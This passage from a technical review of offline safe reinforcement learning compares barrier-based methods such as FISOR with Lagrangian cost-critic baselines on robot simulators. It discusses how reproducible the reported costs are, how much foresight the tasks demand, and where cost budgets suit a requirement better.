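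The higher rewards in the first two simulators suggest that FISOR is conservative partly because of its policy, not only because of its safety values. FOCAL is also much faster because it does not generate each action iteratively. It took 1.4 seconds to run a thousand steps with the walker, while FISOR took about 18 seconds.

Cost-based methods did poorly in this comparison. BCQ-Lagrangian's average normalized cost ranged from 7.5 to 12.6 across the three simulators, and COptiDICE's ranged from 7.0 to 10.3. CDT's averages were lower, from 1.5 to 3.7, but it still exceeded the budget on most tasks.

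### The same baseline with very different scores

These averages would be stronger evidence against cost critics if the baselines performed consistently. Multiplying each normalized cost by its budget gives the average number of violations per episode, which makes the Swimmer results comparable:

| Experiment | BCQ-Lagrangian | COptiDICE | FISOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabbara and Sibai | 56 | 33 | 0.2 |
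| Keswani and colleagues | 41 | 236 | 0 |
| Tayal and colleagues, EpiFlow | 291 | 387 | 1 |

COptiDICE's violations vary more than tenfold, while FISOR's stay at one or fewer. COptiDICE's results differ even more on the eight Bullet tasks. It met the budget on all eight in the EpiFlow experiments, averaging about one unit of cost per episode, but on only one in Keswani and colleagues' experiments, where it averaged 38 units.

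The budgets given to the algorithms during training, the number of training steps, or the choice of checkpoint could explain some of this. A paper's choice of baseline settings can make COptiDICE one of the safest methods or one of the least safe. FISOR's consistently low cost is some evidence that methods without a budget to tune are easier to reproduce, at least when the target is almost no violations.

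The smaller differences are uncertain because Wang and Zhang trained only three policies per task, as did Keswani and colleagues. On one car navigation task, FOCAL's average normalized cost was 0.65, with a standard deviation of 1.10 across training runs. At least one of its three policies must therefore have exceeded the budget, although the table lists the method as safe.

### How much foresight do the tasks require?

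The speed-limit tasks hardly test whether a method can recognize states from which a violation is unavoidable. A robot's actions change its speed almost at once, so a robot just below the limit can usually avoid exceeding it. The constraint function is therefore roughly a valid barrier, as 25 − v was in the earlier car example. This may be why Tabbara and Sibai could label every state below the limit as safe.

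These tasks test precision. They reward moving fast, so the best safe policy stays just below the speed limit, where small errors cause violations. A method can avoid violations by moving slowly, as V-OCBF's low rewards illustrate, so its cost means little without its reward.

Driving among other cars, avoiding obstacles and crossing the river require more foresight than staying under a speed limit, so MoViL's MetaDrive results and V-OCBF's boat results are more relevant to the main advantage of a barrier than results on speed-limit tasks. The two methods have not been compared with each other on these problems, and the boat has only two state variables.

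The benchmark logs also contain many violations. When Xue and colleagues removed these violations, FISOR was unsafe on every task. Low costs after training on the standard logs therefore don't show that a method would be safe if trained on logs of careful driving.

### Where cost critics fit better

Lagrangian methods are designed to use their cost budget, whereas V-OCBF and FISOR are designed to avoid all violations. Ranking them by how close they come to zero cost therefore favours V-OCBF and FISOR. A normalized cost of 0.9 is a success for a Lagrangian method, even though it is much higher than 0.04. However, BCQ-Lagrangian's cost of 4.37 in MetaDrive is far above even its own budget.

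A fairer test would train cost critics with several budgets, including some near zero, and barriers with several safety margins, then compare rewards at equal cost. The existing scores suggest that which method does better would depend on the budget. On the ball's corridor task in Wang and Zhang's experiments, CDT got a reward of 0.88 at a normalized cost of 0.86, while MoViL got 0.30 at zero cost, so CDT is much better for a user who can accept that cost.

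Some requirements limit a total over time. For example, a warehouse robot might be allowed to block a walkway for ten seconds an hour. A cost critic can use this allowance directly. An ordinary barrier would either forbid the walkway or ignore it, unless the state included how much of the allowance remained. The dataset would then have to cover many combinations of position and remaining allowance.

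Cost critics also handle unavoidable risk better. Suppose a gust of wind has a one in 10,000 chance of pushing a drone out of its permitted area at each step, whatever the drone does. No state is then strictly viable, because no policy can rule out a violation forever. A method that looks only for viable states therefore cannot rank policies. A cost critic would estimate about 0.1 expected violations over 1,000 steps of careful flying, and more for reckless flying.

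A log is also better suited to learning averages than worst cases. It usually records only one next state for each state and action, but averages can still be accurate because good and bad luck cancel out over many similar entries. The EpiFlow paper acknowledges that its method assumes deterministic transitions, since one recorded next state doesn't reveal the worst possible one. As future work, it proposes risk measures that account for how severe violations are.

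Finally, a cost critic needs only the recorded costs, whereas V-OCBF needs a constraint function ℓ. FISOR, FOCAL and MoViL can also work from cost flags, but MoViL assumes that the cost depends only on the next state. A cost critic can handle costs that depend on the action, such as the energy a motor uses or the wear caused by hard braking.

A system with both kinds of requirement can combine the two approaches. For example, a cost-constrained policy could limit brake wear while a safety filter prevents collisions. Tabbara and Sibai's experiments come closest to this, but their policies and filters enforced the same speed limit.
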